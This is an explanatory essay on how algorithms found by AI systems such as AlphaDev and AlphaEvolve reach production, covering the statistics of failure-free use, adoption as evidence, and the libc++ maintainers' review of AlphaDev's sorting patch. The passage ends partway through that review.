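# Production adoption as verification of algorithms discovered by AI

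## How an algorithm found by AI reaches production

AI systems now search for new algorithms, and engineers have adopted some of the results, putting them into software or hardware that people or businesses rely on. Examples include sorting routines in a widely used C++ library, a rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers, and faster programs for training Google's Gemini models. Engineers adopted several of these algorithms before anyone had published a paper about them, so their use has come to serve as evidence that they work.

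Adoption in production is some evidence that an algorithm works, because engineers who keep a system running are reluctant to add unfamiliar code to it. But "it works" can mean several things, and the engineers who accept an algorithm have usually checked only some of them. Which ones they checked depends on the steps between the AI search and the running system.

### How the two systems search

The best-known cases come from two systems built at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The older one, AlphaDev, is a specialized program from before language models took over most of this work. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes its search as a single-player game. The sorting routine starts empty, and at each turn AlphaDev adds one assembly instruction, a command that the processor carries out directly. It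 then runs the unfinished routine on test inputs and computes a reward from the number of correct outputs and the routine's speed (or its length, where length is a good guide to speed). A neural network learns from these rewards which instructions look promising, a method called reinforcement learning, and a tree search explores the routines they could lead to. For lists of three items, the search found a routine of 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. For five items it needed 42 instead of 46, and for four it matched the human 28.

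Short lists matter because a program sorts a long list by breaking it into many short ones. A C++ library needs C++ code, so the team translated the assembly instructions into C++ by hand. For five items, they chose a 43-instruction version over the 42-instruction one because it gave more efficient C++. The library's reviewers therefore received a human translation of the AI's find, and each user's compiler turns that translation back into instructions that may differ from the originals.

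AlphaEvolve uses language models to edit ordinary source code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a program with marked blocks that the system may rewrite, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate. The initial program must run and solve the problem, however badly, and is often the algorithm already in use. AlphaEvolve then repeatedly draws some earlier programs and their scores from a database, puts them into a prompt, and has a language model propose an edit. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program, which is added to the database with its score for use in later prompts. The database holds a varied population as well as the best program so far, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that a better one needs. Tests that need little computing run first and reject the obvious failures, which leaves computing time for more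 demanding tests. Scoring a single candidate can take on the order of 100 hours of computing.

The language models can propose nonsense without much harm, because nonsense scores badly. The weak point is the evaluator, which a person wrote. The search can discard any property that the evaluator does not measure. If the evaluator rewards speed but checks the answers on too few inputs, a fast program with a rare fault can get the highest score.

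AlphaEvolve itself has since become a product. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May, describes the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure after pilot testing. Google Cloud opened it to all customers in July.

### From a score to a running system

After an algorithm found by AI gets the winning score, it reaches the running system by a route that engineers had worked out long before for human-written code. The rule for Google's data centers is an example. It is a heuristic, a rule that usually gives good results but isn't guaranteed to give the best one. When a job arrives, it ranks the machines that could take the job.

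An algorithm's route to production begins with the evaluator, which automatically scores each program by criteria set in advance by the engineer who wrote it. For the scheduling rule, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that replayed historical snapshots of jobs and machines. When the search stops, the engineer sees each program's score next to that of the baseline, the older algorithm used for comparison.

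The top score on such a list overstates how good the winning candidate is. Suppose that 1,000 candidates are all exactly as good as the baseline, and that each score carries a normally distributed random error. The highest-scoring candidate will look, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is, even though none of them improves on the baseline. A candidate can also fit the quirks of the data that the evaluator uses. The next step is therefore a held-out test, which uses data that the search did not use. Google's team ran the scheduling rule on an unseen set of recent jobs and machines before releasing it. For one of the programs that train Gemini, they gave half of the collected input sizes to the search and kept the other half for the test. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of AI search applied to ranking systems, recommends that teams "let a held-out audit, not the loop's own scores,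 decide what counts." It also advises them to measure the noise in their evaluation before they start, and to confirm with one hand-built candidate that there are effects larger than the noise to find. A member of the team that ran the search usually makes the decision at this step, based on one comparison on fresh data.

AlphaDev is a partial exception. Its test inputs for sorting three items included every unsorted sequence of that length, which left little to hold out for a separate test of correctness. The team did check speed separately, timing candidates on ten machines during training and the finished routines again on 100.

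After the held-out test, someone outside the search decides whether to accept the code. At Google a human reviewer has to approve every code change, whether a person or a machine wrote it, as Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025) note in *ECO*, a paper on another of the company's code-optimizing systems. Reviewers there and elsewhere are code owners or maintainers, whose approval a change needs before it enters a code base. A reviewer typically sees the edited lines, the results of automatic tests and a summary of the timings. The reviewer doesn't see the thousands of rejected candidates, and usually gets no explanation of why the winner is faster unless a person has worked one out. Readability matters a great deal at this stage. Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, a few lines of arithmetic on processor and memory use, to a solution from deep reinforcement learning,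 both because it performed better and because engineers could read, debug and predict it.

Customers of the commercial version of AlphaEvolve supply the baseline and the scoring, and they run the candidates in their own test environment before deployment, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, told Google, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." In a small company, one person may do all three, which makes the review less independent.

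After approval, careful operators release a change to a small share of their machines and widen the release as long as nothing goes wrong, so that a bad change hurts few users. Novikov and colleagues report that Google rolled the scheduling rule out to all the machines in its data centers, but they do not describe any stages. The maintainers of an open-source library cannot choose what share of machines receives a change. In libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project and the home of AlphaDev's sorting code, an accepted change joins the main branch, goes out with a later release, and reaches users' programs when their developers upgrade and recompile. The maintainers control the merge and perhaps the release.

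Monitoring differs in the same way. Google samples the performance of all its running applications, and Lin and colleagues describe how engineers use these samples to trace a change in resource use to a particular code change. Detecting a gain of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, the figure Google gives for the scheduling rule, takes monitoring of this kind. The maintainers of libc++ have no comparable data and learn of problems from automated tests and from users who file reports.

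If something goes wrong after a change is accepted or deployed, engineers can revert it, which means taking it out. The people who own the code or run the affected service usually decide whether to do this, and they need little proof. A suspicious graph or one credible bug report may be enough, since the old version is still available and they can find the exact fault later.

### Six claims that need separate evidence

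An algorithm that has reached production by this route has earned some trust, but that trust may not extend to every claim made about it. The statement that an AI found a better algorithm can combine at least six claims, which are independent enough that any one of them can be true while another is false.

| Claim | What it means for an algorithm | The driver's new route |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | It gives a right answer for every input it should handle | It does lead to the office, but takes longer than the old one (no improvement) |
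| Improvement | It beats the baseline on a stated measure, such as speed | It saves ten minutes, but because of fewer traffic lights, not the shorter distance that the driver credits (wrong cause) |
| Cause | The gain comes from the feature that its finders credit | Fewer lights do explain the saving, but on market days a closed street wipes it out (no generality) |
| Generality | The gain holds on other data, machines or tasks | It is quicker on every day of the year, but the neighbors have driven it for decades (no novelty) |
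| Novelty | Nobody had found the algorithm before | Nobody has driven it before, but a still quicker route exists (no optimality) |
| Optimality | No algorithm can do better on the stated measure | No route is quicker, but the old one was just as quick (no improvement) |

Mankowitz and colleagues made claims of all six kinds for AlphaDev. They released exhaustive tests of the routines' correctness and reported that the C++ versions beat the old library code. They credited the gain to branchless code, which selects values with conditional-move instructions and so avoids jumps that the processor could mispredict, and to the "swap move", a trick that saves an instruction in a standard sorting pattern. To show generality, they measured gains on three families of processors and used AlphaDev to speed up an unrelated routine that decodes integers in a data format. They called the sorting routines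 "hitherto unknown". They claimed optimality only for sorting three items, where a brute-force search through roughly 10<sup>32</sup> programs took more than three days and found no solution shorter than 17 instructions. The search tested length under their rules, not speed, and was infeasible for four or more items.

The steps to production test some claims about an algorithm more thoroughly than others. Evaluators measure whether it is correct on a set of inputs and how much it improves on the baseline. A held-out test gives some evidence that the results extend to new data of the same kind. Reviewers look for errors that the tests missed, and monitoring shows whether the improvement holds up in real use. Nobody has to check whether the algorithm is new or whether a better one exists. A scheduling rule is just as useful to a data-center operator if it was already in an old textbook. A maintainer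 can also reasonably accept a routine that is faster on every benchmark while misunderstanding why it is faster.

### Adoption first, publication second

Referees of a scientific journal are supposed to probe novelty and cause, but AlphaDev's sorting routines went out to users before they had done so. The routines entered libc++ on 8 April 2022. In the note accompanying the change, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi (2022) stated that reinforcement learning had generated them, but did not name AlphaDev. *Nature* received the paper by Mankowitz and colleagues on 25 July, three and a half months after the code was added. It accepted the paper on 23 March 2023 and published it on 7 June, 14 months after the code was added.

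The libc++ maintainers had no referee reports when they decided to adopt the routines, so the *Nature* referees played no part in that decision. If anything, the adoption supported the paper, since its abstract presents the library's acceptance of the routines as one of its results. The paper and the merge are not fully independent confirmations, because the referees already knew that the maintainers had accepted the routines.

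The scheduling rule ran for more than a year before any public account of it appeared. When Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system on 14 May 2025, the rule had been "in production for over a year", so it was in use by spring 2024. The white paper came out the same week. Novikov and colleagues posted it to a preprint server on 16 June, and its record there lists no journal publication.

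The two cases also differ in how far outsiders could check the results without peer review. Anyone could download the sorting code and time it from the day it entered libc++. The white paper gives the formula for the scheduling rule, but only Google can measure the gain, because it depends on Google's own jobs and machines.

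## What failure-free use can prove in principle

Outsiders who cannot measure an algorithm's gain may still learn that it has stayed in use, apparently without trouble. Computer scientists argued about what such a record proves long before AI systems searched for algorithms. The argument began as part of a dispute about mathematical proof.

### Proof, use and trust

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that a proof alone doesn't make mathematicians believe a theorem. Their confidence grows as colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate and generalize it. This process can be slow. Kempe's proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Use also adds confidence. A theorem becomes more credible when larger proofs rely on it without reaching contradictions,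 and people trust the equations for stress in materials partly because bridges designed with them stay up.

They were arguing against program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They expected it to fail because nobody would read the long, tedious proofs, so no community could come to trust them. They also predicted that no automatic checker would ever pass a real-life program. They were wrong about the checker, since researchers have verified a C compiler and an operating-system kernel, but their case for learning from use doesn't depend on that prediction.

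Their example was Reverse Cuthill-McKee, an algorithm that reorders a large system of equations so that a computer can solve it with less work. Laboratory tests, field trials and production use had shown for years that it was far better than the plain Cuthill-McKee algorithm before anyone proved it. In the meantime, as De Millo and colleagues put it, "programmers perversely went on using it." An algorithm found by AI often has the same kind of support, with good evidence of improvement but no theory to explain it. The programmers also took little risk, because a poor ordering wastes computing time but still leads to the right solution. Google's scheduling rule is similarly safe, since any machine with room for a job is an acceptable choice, but a sorting routine is riskier because a wrongly sorted list can spoil whatever the program does next.

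One critic, in *Letter to the Editor* (1979), complained that the paper had framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and a kind of verification that only the most naive proponents wanted. The philosopher James Fetzer then attacked verification on different grounds in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that a program is a causal model of that structure, and no proof can guarantee how it will perform. Critics replied in *Editorial Process Verification* that Fetzer had misrepresented the field's goals, which did not include an absolute guarantee.

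Fetzer's distinction helps to separate two kinds of evidence about AlphaDev's routines. Running a sorting routine on every possible ordering of three items tests the algorithm. A year of use tests the whole system that users depend on, including the human translation into C++, the compiler and the processor, but only on the inputs that occurred.

By the 1990s the puzzle was why unproved software worked so well. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, cited an analysis of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only ten or so. Hoare gave much of the credit to design reviews, testing and deliberate over-engineering. Another part of the explanation is that people use even general-purpose programs in very stereotyped ways, so they exercise only a tiny proportion of the possible paths through the code. Early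 use exposes the faults on the common paths, while faults on rarely used paths remain.

By Hoare's rough estimate, a typical newly found error in a mature system may be one that would not occur again for five thousand years. If users still find a hundred such errors a year, the code must contain about half a million. Even if programmers fixed every error as it was found, they would need a thousand years to reduce the error rate by a fifth. So a program can work well for years and still contain many faults, and a failure-free record is better evidence that failures are rare than that faults are absent.

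### The arithmetic of a clean record

How rare depends on the number of uses. Let *p* be the probability that a single use fails, and suppose that each use is an independent draw from the same mix of inputs. The chance of *n* uses without failure is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

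Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication of an operation. At *n* = 30, the rule gives a bound of 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

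Suppose a new library routine has handled 3 million calls without a failure. The rule puts the upper bound on its failure rate at one per million calls. If programs call the routine a billion times a day, that bound allows a thousand failures a day. After a full day without a failure at that volume, the bound falls to about three per billion calls, which still allows about three failures the next day. In general, *n* uses without a failure are compatible with about three failures in the next *n*.

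The bound is not a forecast. It rules out failure rates that would have made the clean record surprising, but it doesn't give the probability that the next stretch of use will be clean too. For that one needs a prior, meaning a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the record began. The traditional choice, which goes back to Laplace, is a uniform prior, under which all values of the success probability *q* = 1 − *p* are equally likely. Zabell (1989) writes Laplace's result as a ratio of two integrals, and the same method answers the question here. Averaged over all values of *q*, the chance of *n* clean uses is

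∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *q*<sup>*n*</sup> d*q* = 1/(*n* + 1)

and the chance of 2*n* clean uses is 1/(2*n* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *n* more clean uses after *n* have already gone well:

(*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1)

For *n* = 10 this is 11/21, or 52%, and for *n* = 1,000 it is 50.02%. The chance that the record will double in length without a failure stays at about 50%, however long the record already is.

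More generally, the chance of *m* further clean uses is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Setting *m* = 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a 95% chance instead of an even one, *m* can be only about one nineteenth of *n*. At a steady rate of use, a year without failure gives a 95% chance of roughly 19 more days without one.

### How much the prior matters

A uniform prior poorly describes what engineers believe about code that has passed its tests, because it treats a failure rate of 90% as being as plausible as one near zero. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses, a uniform prior also gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the program never fails, so no amount of use can support that hypothesis. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative prior that gives it a positive probability.

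Suppose an observer gives a 1% chance that a routine never fails and spreads the other 99% evenly over all failure rates. After 1,000 clean uses, the 1% has grown to 91%, and the chance of another 1,000 clean uses is about 95%, compared with 50% if the observer had spread the full 100% evenly. The 1% grows this much because most of the failure rates in that even spread would have produced a failure within the first few uses. If the only alternative is that the routine fails once in a million uses, the 1% barely moves, because such a routine has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 uses without a failure.

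*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failure has occurred, and recommends using whatever information is available. AlphaDev's short sorting routines come with such information, because the inventors' exhaustive tests give engineers a strong reason to believe, before any use, that the routines are perfect. Engineers have no comparable reason when a program has too many possible inputs to test.

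Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how strong the prior has to be. They measured use in hours rather than separate calls, and with a flat prior on the failure rate they got the same result: after *t* hours without failure, there is a 50:50 chance of another *t*. They then imagined an assessor who can test for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The assessor has to start out believing that this chance is 45.8%. The 1,000 hours without failure then raise it by 4.2 percentage points to 50%.

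The prior could come from the search system's track record, but that record may be a weak guide to a new algorithm. If AlphaEvolve's earlier finds have all held up in production, that is some reason to trust the next one before anyone has used it. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same argument about software development methods. Starting from ignorance, *n* successes in *n* projects give the next project a success probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten out of ten gives 92%. They thought even this figure was optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. A scheduling rule and a matrix-multiplication kernel, for example, may have little in common beyond the search system that found them.

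### Why very high reliability stays out of reach

A bound of one failure in a million uses is enough for most software, but civil transport planes are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. The 50:50 result implies that an observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation to believe that even the median time to failure was that long.

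Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test directly for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. That probability corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy of the system would wait, on average, 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would be 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help much, because the frequent ones appear first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure data from one experimental program and estimated that the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would take 340,000 years to appear.

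A fleet of a million machines running the same program accumulates 3 billion hours of use in about four months, which no laboratory could match. This is the strongest argument for treating production use as evidence of correctness. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some complex products had shown very high reliability through the use of many copies. Their example was the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They noted that this was before the large outage of 15 January 1990.

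Safety engineers have tried to turn records of use into formal evidence. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems whose failure could hurt people. An annex to its 2010 edition gives guidelines for judging existing software by its operating history. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a project, then under way, to define when such software counts as "proven in use". The project's requirements referred to this annex. The paper also tabulates the failure-free hours a developer would need. The last column below converts its 95% figures into calendar time for 10,000 machines running around the clock.

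| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | Time on 10,000 machines (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 | 460,000 | 30 hours |
| Below 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 million | 4.6 million | 12.5 days |
| Below 10<sup>−7</sup> | 30 million | 46 million | 125 days |
| Below 10<sup>−8</sup> | 300 million | 460 million | 3.4 years |

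The hours for 95% confidence again follow the rule of three, and those for 99% use 4.6 (−ln 0.01) instead of 3. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while recognizing that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant had to be safe even if the software failed that often.

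Ladkin and Littlewood worried mainly about developers who collect enough hours and "put in the numbers". They describe a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than twice what the table requires for a failure rate below 10<sup>−7</sup>. The calculation needs separate runs that start afresh, and for an operating system one run lasts from start-up to shut-down. Everything the system receives in that time counts as a single input, which will almost certainly never recur in the same form. The 100 million hours therefore don't support the conclusion that the failure rate is below 10<sup>−7</sup>.

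A short sorting routine suits the mathematics much better than a scheduling rule does, because it keeps no data between calls. But sorting the same list a million times tests its logic only once. Each job a scheduling rule places changes which machines have room for the next one, so its uses are not independent, and counting placements overstates the evidence.

### When the future does not resemble the past

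All of these calculations assume that the future operational profile, the mix of inputs a program receives in use, will match the past one. Suppose a program always fails on one unusual kind of input, which makes up one in 10 million of its uses today. It has a 90% chance of getting through a million uses without a failure. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million uses, which is correct for the present users. But if one in a hundred of a new customer's inputs is of this kind, that customer will see 10,000 failures per million uses.

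Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two profiles be identical, not just similar, and give an example. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's logs leave it out because it isn't part of ordinary operation. A customer who doesn't know about the mode may reproduce the supplier's conditions in every other respect but occasionally send that combination, and the software will fail.

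A program's profile also includes its surroundings, even those its developers believe are irrelevant. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Years of failure-free use would not have revealed this dependence, because the signal had always been there.

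The program itself can also change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that after a repair, confidence that no new fault was introduced requires another long period without failure. A similar problem arises for library code even when nobody edits it, because a new compiler may translate the same C++ into different instructions.

### When nobody notices the failures

A failure record includes only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. If users notice a fraction *d* of failures, the rule of three limits the rate of noticed failures, *pd*, so the bound on the true rate *p* becomes 3/(*nd*). If they notice one failure in a hundred, a million uses give the same bound as 10,000 perfectly monitored ones. If a kind of failure always goes unnoticed, no amount of use provides evidence about it. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore require perfect failure detection, including failures that other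 failures mask.

Ordinary software falls well short of that. Hoare observed that programmers who run into an anomaly often find it easier to adapt their own code than to report it. Good engineering can hide faults too. Many systems check their own records, reset suspicious entries to safe values and restart quickly after an error, so a telephone exchange, for example, can occasionally lose data without anyone noticing.

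How likely people are to notice an error depends on the algorithm. They will notice a sorting routine that crashes the program but may miss one that swaps two entries in a long report. A kernel that returns slightly inaccurate numbers during AI training might only make the model a little worse, and engineers could blame that on many other things. A scheduling rule has no single right answer to check its choices against, and it can place thousands of jobs badly without causing anything people would log as a failure. The absence of failures is therefore weak evidence for the rule, and its owners have to compare total use of capacity with what the old rule would have achieved.

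### Adoption as a costly signal

Another argument for trusting adopted algorithms rests on what engineers risk by adopting them, regardless of how many times the algorithms have been used. Engineers who adopt a bad algorithm face outages, wasted machines and repair work. Their decision therefore shows what they believe after looking at the evidence, and it deserves more weight than praise, which carries no such risk. Hoare observed more generally that error rates in industry fall dramatically when the cost of errors returns from the customer to whoever caused them.

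Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the candidates reaching the final decision are good, meaning that they are correct and beat the baseline in the adopter's own setting. Careful engineers adopt 80% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad. Out of 100 candidates, they adopt 24 good and 7 bad, so an outsider who learns of an adoption should raise the probability that the algorithm is good from 30% to 24/31, or 77%. The size of this increase depends mostly on how rarely engineers adopt bad candidates. If mistakes did little harm and engineers adopted 40% of the bad candidates, they would adopt 28 bad ones, and the probability would rise only to 46%.

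So it matters who is harmed when an adopted algorithm is faulty. Google bears the cost of a bad scheduling rule directly, because it has to buy more machines. A faulty sorting routine in an open-source library mostly harms other people's programs, though its maintainers get bug reports and lose reputation. Easy reverts limit the damage in both cases, so it makes sense to try an algorithm on weaker evidence, and outsiders can therefore infer less from the decision to try it.

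Adoption is also weaker evidence when the inventor and adopter are the same company. A company that has built an AI system for finding algorithms benefits from announcing that it uses the results, and this benefit can offset some of the drawbacks of a mediocre algorithm. If the prospect of an announcement led its engineers to adopt 90% of good candidates and 45% of bad ones, the outsider's 30% would rise to only 46%. The operators may also rely on the inventors' tests without running their own, in which case the tests and the adoption should be counted as one piece of evidence.

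Adoption inside the company can be stronger evidence than these numbers suggest. Colleagues can inspect the code, the data and the failed attempts, which an outside customer may never see. A company that overrates its own algorithm still pays for the wasted machines, and the team that runs a data center may have its own goals and little interest in another team's publicity. However, outsiders rarely know how independent the two teams were.

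Announcing only successes hides how many candidates there were. It does not by itself change the 77%, which already applies only to algorithms that engineers adopted. But suppose the company had considered 100 algorithms, of which 3 were good. The same careful engineers as in the first example would adopt, on average, 2.4 good ones and 9.7 bad ones, so only 20% of the adopted algorithms would be good. An outsider who reads one announcement can't tell which situation produced it.

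Outsiders lose a second source of evidence when a company doesn't disclose which adopted algorithms it later withdraws. Suppose that after a year 95% of the good adopted algorithms are still in use, but only 30% of the bad ones. Anyone can see whether code is still in a public repository, so survival for a year raises the estimated probability that the algorithm is good from 77% to 92%. If a company announces only its adoptions, outsiders can't observe survival, and the estimate stays at 77% however many years pass.

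## What the maintainers of libc++ checked in AlphaDev's sorting code

The libc++ project's review discussions are public, so anyone can read what the maintainers asked before they accepted AlphaDev's sorting routines. The review of the patch, numbered D118029, lasted 74 days, from 24 January to 8 April 2022. Marco Gelmi, who had a google.com address, submitted the patch and answered the comments. Most of the comments came from Nikolas Klauser, Arthur O'Dwyer and Louis Dionne. O'Dwyer told Gelmi that Dionne would be the "ultimate arbiter".

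Gelmi disclosed the use of reinforcement learning on the first day, but the reviewers did not bring it up in their comments. They asked about speed, tests and coding rules, as they might for any change to a standard library.

The patch grew from one changed file in its first version to four in the merged version, where almost three quarters of the changed lines were in tests.

### The code under review

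The routines consist of two small operations. The first, a conditional swap, puts two items, *x* and *y*, in order. In the simplified version below, `r ? a : b` means "*a* if *r* is true, otherwise *b*".

```
r   = x < y
tmp = r ? x : y
y   = r ? y : x
x   = tmp
```

The processor can make each of these choices with a conditional move, so it has no jump to predict.

The second operation takes three items, of which the last two are already in order, and sorts all three:

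```
r   = z < x
tmp = r ? z : x
z   = r ? x : z
r   = tmp < y
x   = r ? x : y
y   = r ? y : tmp
```

After the third line, *z* holds the largest item and *tmp* holds the smaller of the old *x* and the old *z*. The last three lines put *tmp* and *y* in order.

Two conditional swaps, first of *x* with *z* and then of *x* with *y*, would do the same job, but the first would end by copying *tmp* back into *x*. The three-element step can omit this copy because *y* was no larger than *z* at the start. If *tmp* is smaller than *y*, it cannot be the old *z*, so it must be the old *x*, which is still in place. Otherwise, *y* belongs in the first position and overwrites whatever was there. This is the "swap move" that Mankowitz and colleagues credited with saving an instruction.

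To sort three items, Gelmi's code applies a conditional swap to the second and third and then runs the three-element step. With the input (5, 1, 3), it goes like this:

| Operation | First | Second | Third | *tmp* in the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 3 | |
| Conditional swap of second and third: 1 < 3, so both stay | 5 | 1 | 3 | |
| Is the third less than the first? 3 < 5, so *tmp* takes the 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
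| The third position takes the 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Is *tmp* less than the second? 3 is not less than 1, so the first position takes the 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| The second position takes *tmp* | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The five-item routine combines three conditional swaps with three of these steps. The four-item routine uses five conditional swaps and none of these steps, which fits the finding that AlphaDev only matched the best human program for four items.

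The three-element step can lose data if its last two items are out of order. Given (3, 3, 1), it returns (3, 3, 3), which is in order but has lost the 1. This kind of error is possible because the new code copies items one at a time. The old routines only swapped items, so a mistake in their logic could misplace an item but not lose it.

### Why a finite test can settle correctness

Three 32-bit integers can take 2<sup>96</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>, combinations of values, far too many to test. But these routines only compare and move the items. Every comparison has the same result for (5, 1, 3) as for (900, −2, 7), so the routine makes the same moves on both, and if it sorts one correctly it also sorts the other. One test for each possible ordering is therefore enough.

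Three items have 13 orderings. Six have no ties, six have exactly one tied pair, and in one all three items are equal. For longer lists, let *a*(*n*) be the number of orderings of *n* items. Choose the *k* items that tie for smallest, and then order the remaining *n* − *k* in any way:

*a*(*n*) = Σ<sub>*k*=1</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *k*) *a*(*n* − *k*), with *a*(0) = 1

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For four items this gives 4 × 13 + 6 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 1 = 75, and for five it gives 541. A complete test of all three routines needs only 629 inputs. These are enough if the comparisons are consistent with each other (if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*), which the C++ standard requires of anyone who calls the library's sort function.

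Mankowitz and colleagues took advantage of this in their exhaustive tests, but the maintainers did not have to rely on those because libc++ already had an exhaustive test of its own. It sorts every possible ordering of up to eight items, including orderings with ties, of which there are 545,835 for eight items alone. But after each sort, the test checked only that the output was in order, so a sort function that replaced every item with a zero would have passed.

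On 23 March, Dionne asked Gelmi, who had submitted the code, for tests on data that is not stored in one continuous block of memory and on items that are not plain numbers. Dionne added that the existing sort tests "might be lacking quite a bit". Gelmi wrote both tests and also noticed the most important gap in the old ones, which checked only the order of the output. Gelmi then added a check that the output contains the same items as the input. Dionne had not asked for this check but welcomed it.

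With that check in place, the libc++ tests cover all 13, 75 and 541 orderings for integers. They run on the compiled C++ that users receive, so they are better evidence about the library than a test of AlphaDev's original assembly code, although another compiler could still introduce an error. The project also runs `std::sort` on lists of 256 to 1,009 items in sawtooth, random, sorted, reversed and partly reversed order. The new routines handle short pieces of these lists, so the tests would catch some errors in how the rest of the sort function calls them.

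Gelmi's code was merged with a small error in the comment above the conditional swap. According to the comment, the comparison of the first item with the second is always true after the swap. That is impossible when the two items are equal, but the code handles ties correctly.

### The first comments

Two days after the submission, Klauser told Gelmi that the benchmarks for four items were "generally pretty bad" and asked whether anything could be done about it. By their own accounts, Klauser had not yet looked closely at the logic, and O'Dwyer, who wrote to Gelmi seven minutes later, had "just glanced briefly" at the code. O'Dwyer had also noticed the results for four items, but did not think anyone cared how fast the library sorts such short lists, as long as the longer ones improved.

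Gelmi replied on 1 February that the routine was very fast on four items in random order and slow only on fixed orderings. The benchmark sorted the same arrangement repeatedly, so the processor could predict almost every jump in the old code correctly, and code without jumps had no advantage. Gelmi suspected that real programs rarely repeat an arrangement like this.

The explanation is plausible and fits the results for random data. It also depends on what data programs sort in practice, which nobody in the discussion had measured. A program that repeatedly sorts short lists already in order resembles the benchmark on which the new code did badly. Klauser nevertheless approved Gelmi's patch the next day, subject to a minor correction, and asked for Dionne's opinion. Klauser wanted to know whether the new functions should belong to the library's binary interface, the set of compiled functions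 that other programs may rely on. The merged code keeps them out of it, so the maintainers can later change or remove them without breaking those programs.

O'Dwyer's quick look also produced a false alarm. When one libc++ function calls another, the call must specify the library's own version. Otherwise the compiler may pick a function of the same name that a user has written for their own data type. O'Dwyer thought one of the new calls broke this rule. When Gelmi could not find the mistake, O'Dwyer rechecked the code and told Gelmi that the line was probably a function declaration, misread as a call.

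Most of the useful findings came in the nine weeks after Klauser's approval on 2 February, which was nine days after the review began. The two reviewers had asked sensible questions by then, but both had said they had not studied the code, so the review would have looked superficial if it had ended there.

### Copied comparators and a test that missed them

The same hurried comment contained a better-founded suspicion about comparators. A comparator is the function that determines which of two items comes first in a sort, and users can supply their own, for example to sort customers by last name. Some comparators carry data, so copying them takes time. The C++ standard allows a library to make these copies, but libc++ avoids them.

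On 10 February O'Dwyer pointed out to Gelmi that the new conditional swap and the three-element step would each copy the comparator every time they ran. A one-word change to each call would prevent this. O'Dwyer was more puzzled that no test had failed. *Test that our algorithms never copy a user-provided comparator* (O'Dwyer, 2021) had added a test for this fault less than three months earlier. The test gives the library's algorithms a comparator that counts its own copies, and it fails if there are more than the test allows, which is zero for sorting.

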